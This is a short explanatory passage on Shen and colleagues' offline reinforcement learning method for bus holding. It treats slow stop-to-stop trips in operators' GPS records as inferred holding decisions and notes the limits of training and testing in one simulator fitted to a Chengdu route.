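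Shen and colleagues designed their method for the GPS records that bus operators already keep. These records don't show decisions to hold a bus, so the method treats an unusually slow trip between two stops as if the bus had waited before leaving. Traffic delays don't depend on the gaps between buses, so these artificial decisions are varied. Training on them produced policies about as good as an online learner's. When they trained on data from a fixed holding rule instead, the policy did worse than the rule, probably because the rule produced a narrower range of actions.

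The training data in these experiments were 50 simulated morning peaks, not the GPS records themselves. Shen and colleagues had fitted the simulator's travel times to records from a route in Chengdu, and the policies were then tested in the same simulator. If real passengers or drivers respond to holding in a way that the simulator leaves out, the error would affect both the training data and the test, so it would not show up in the scores.
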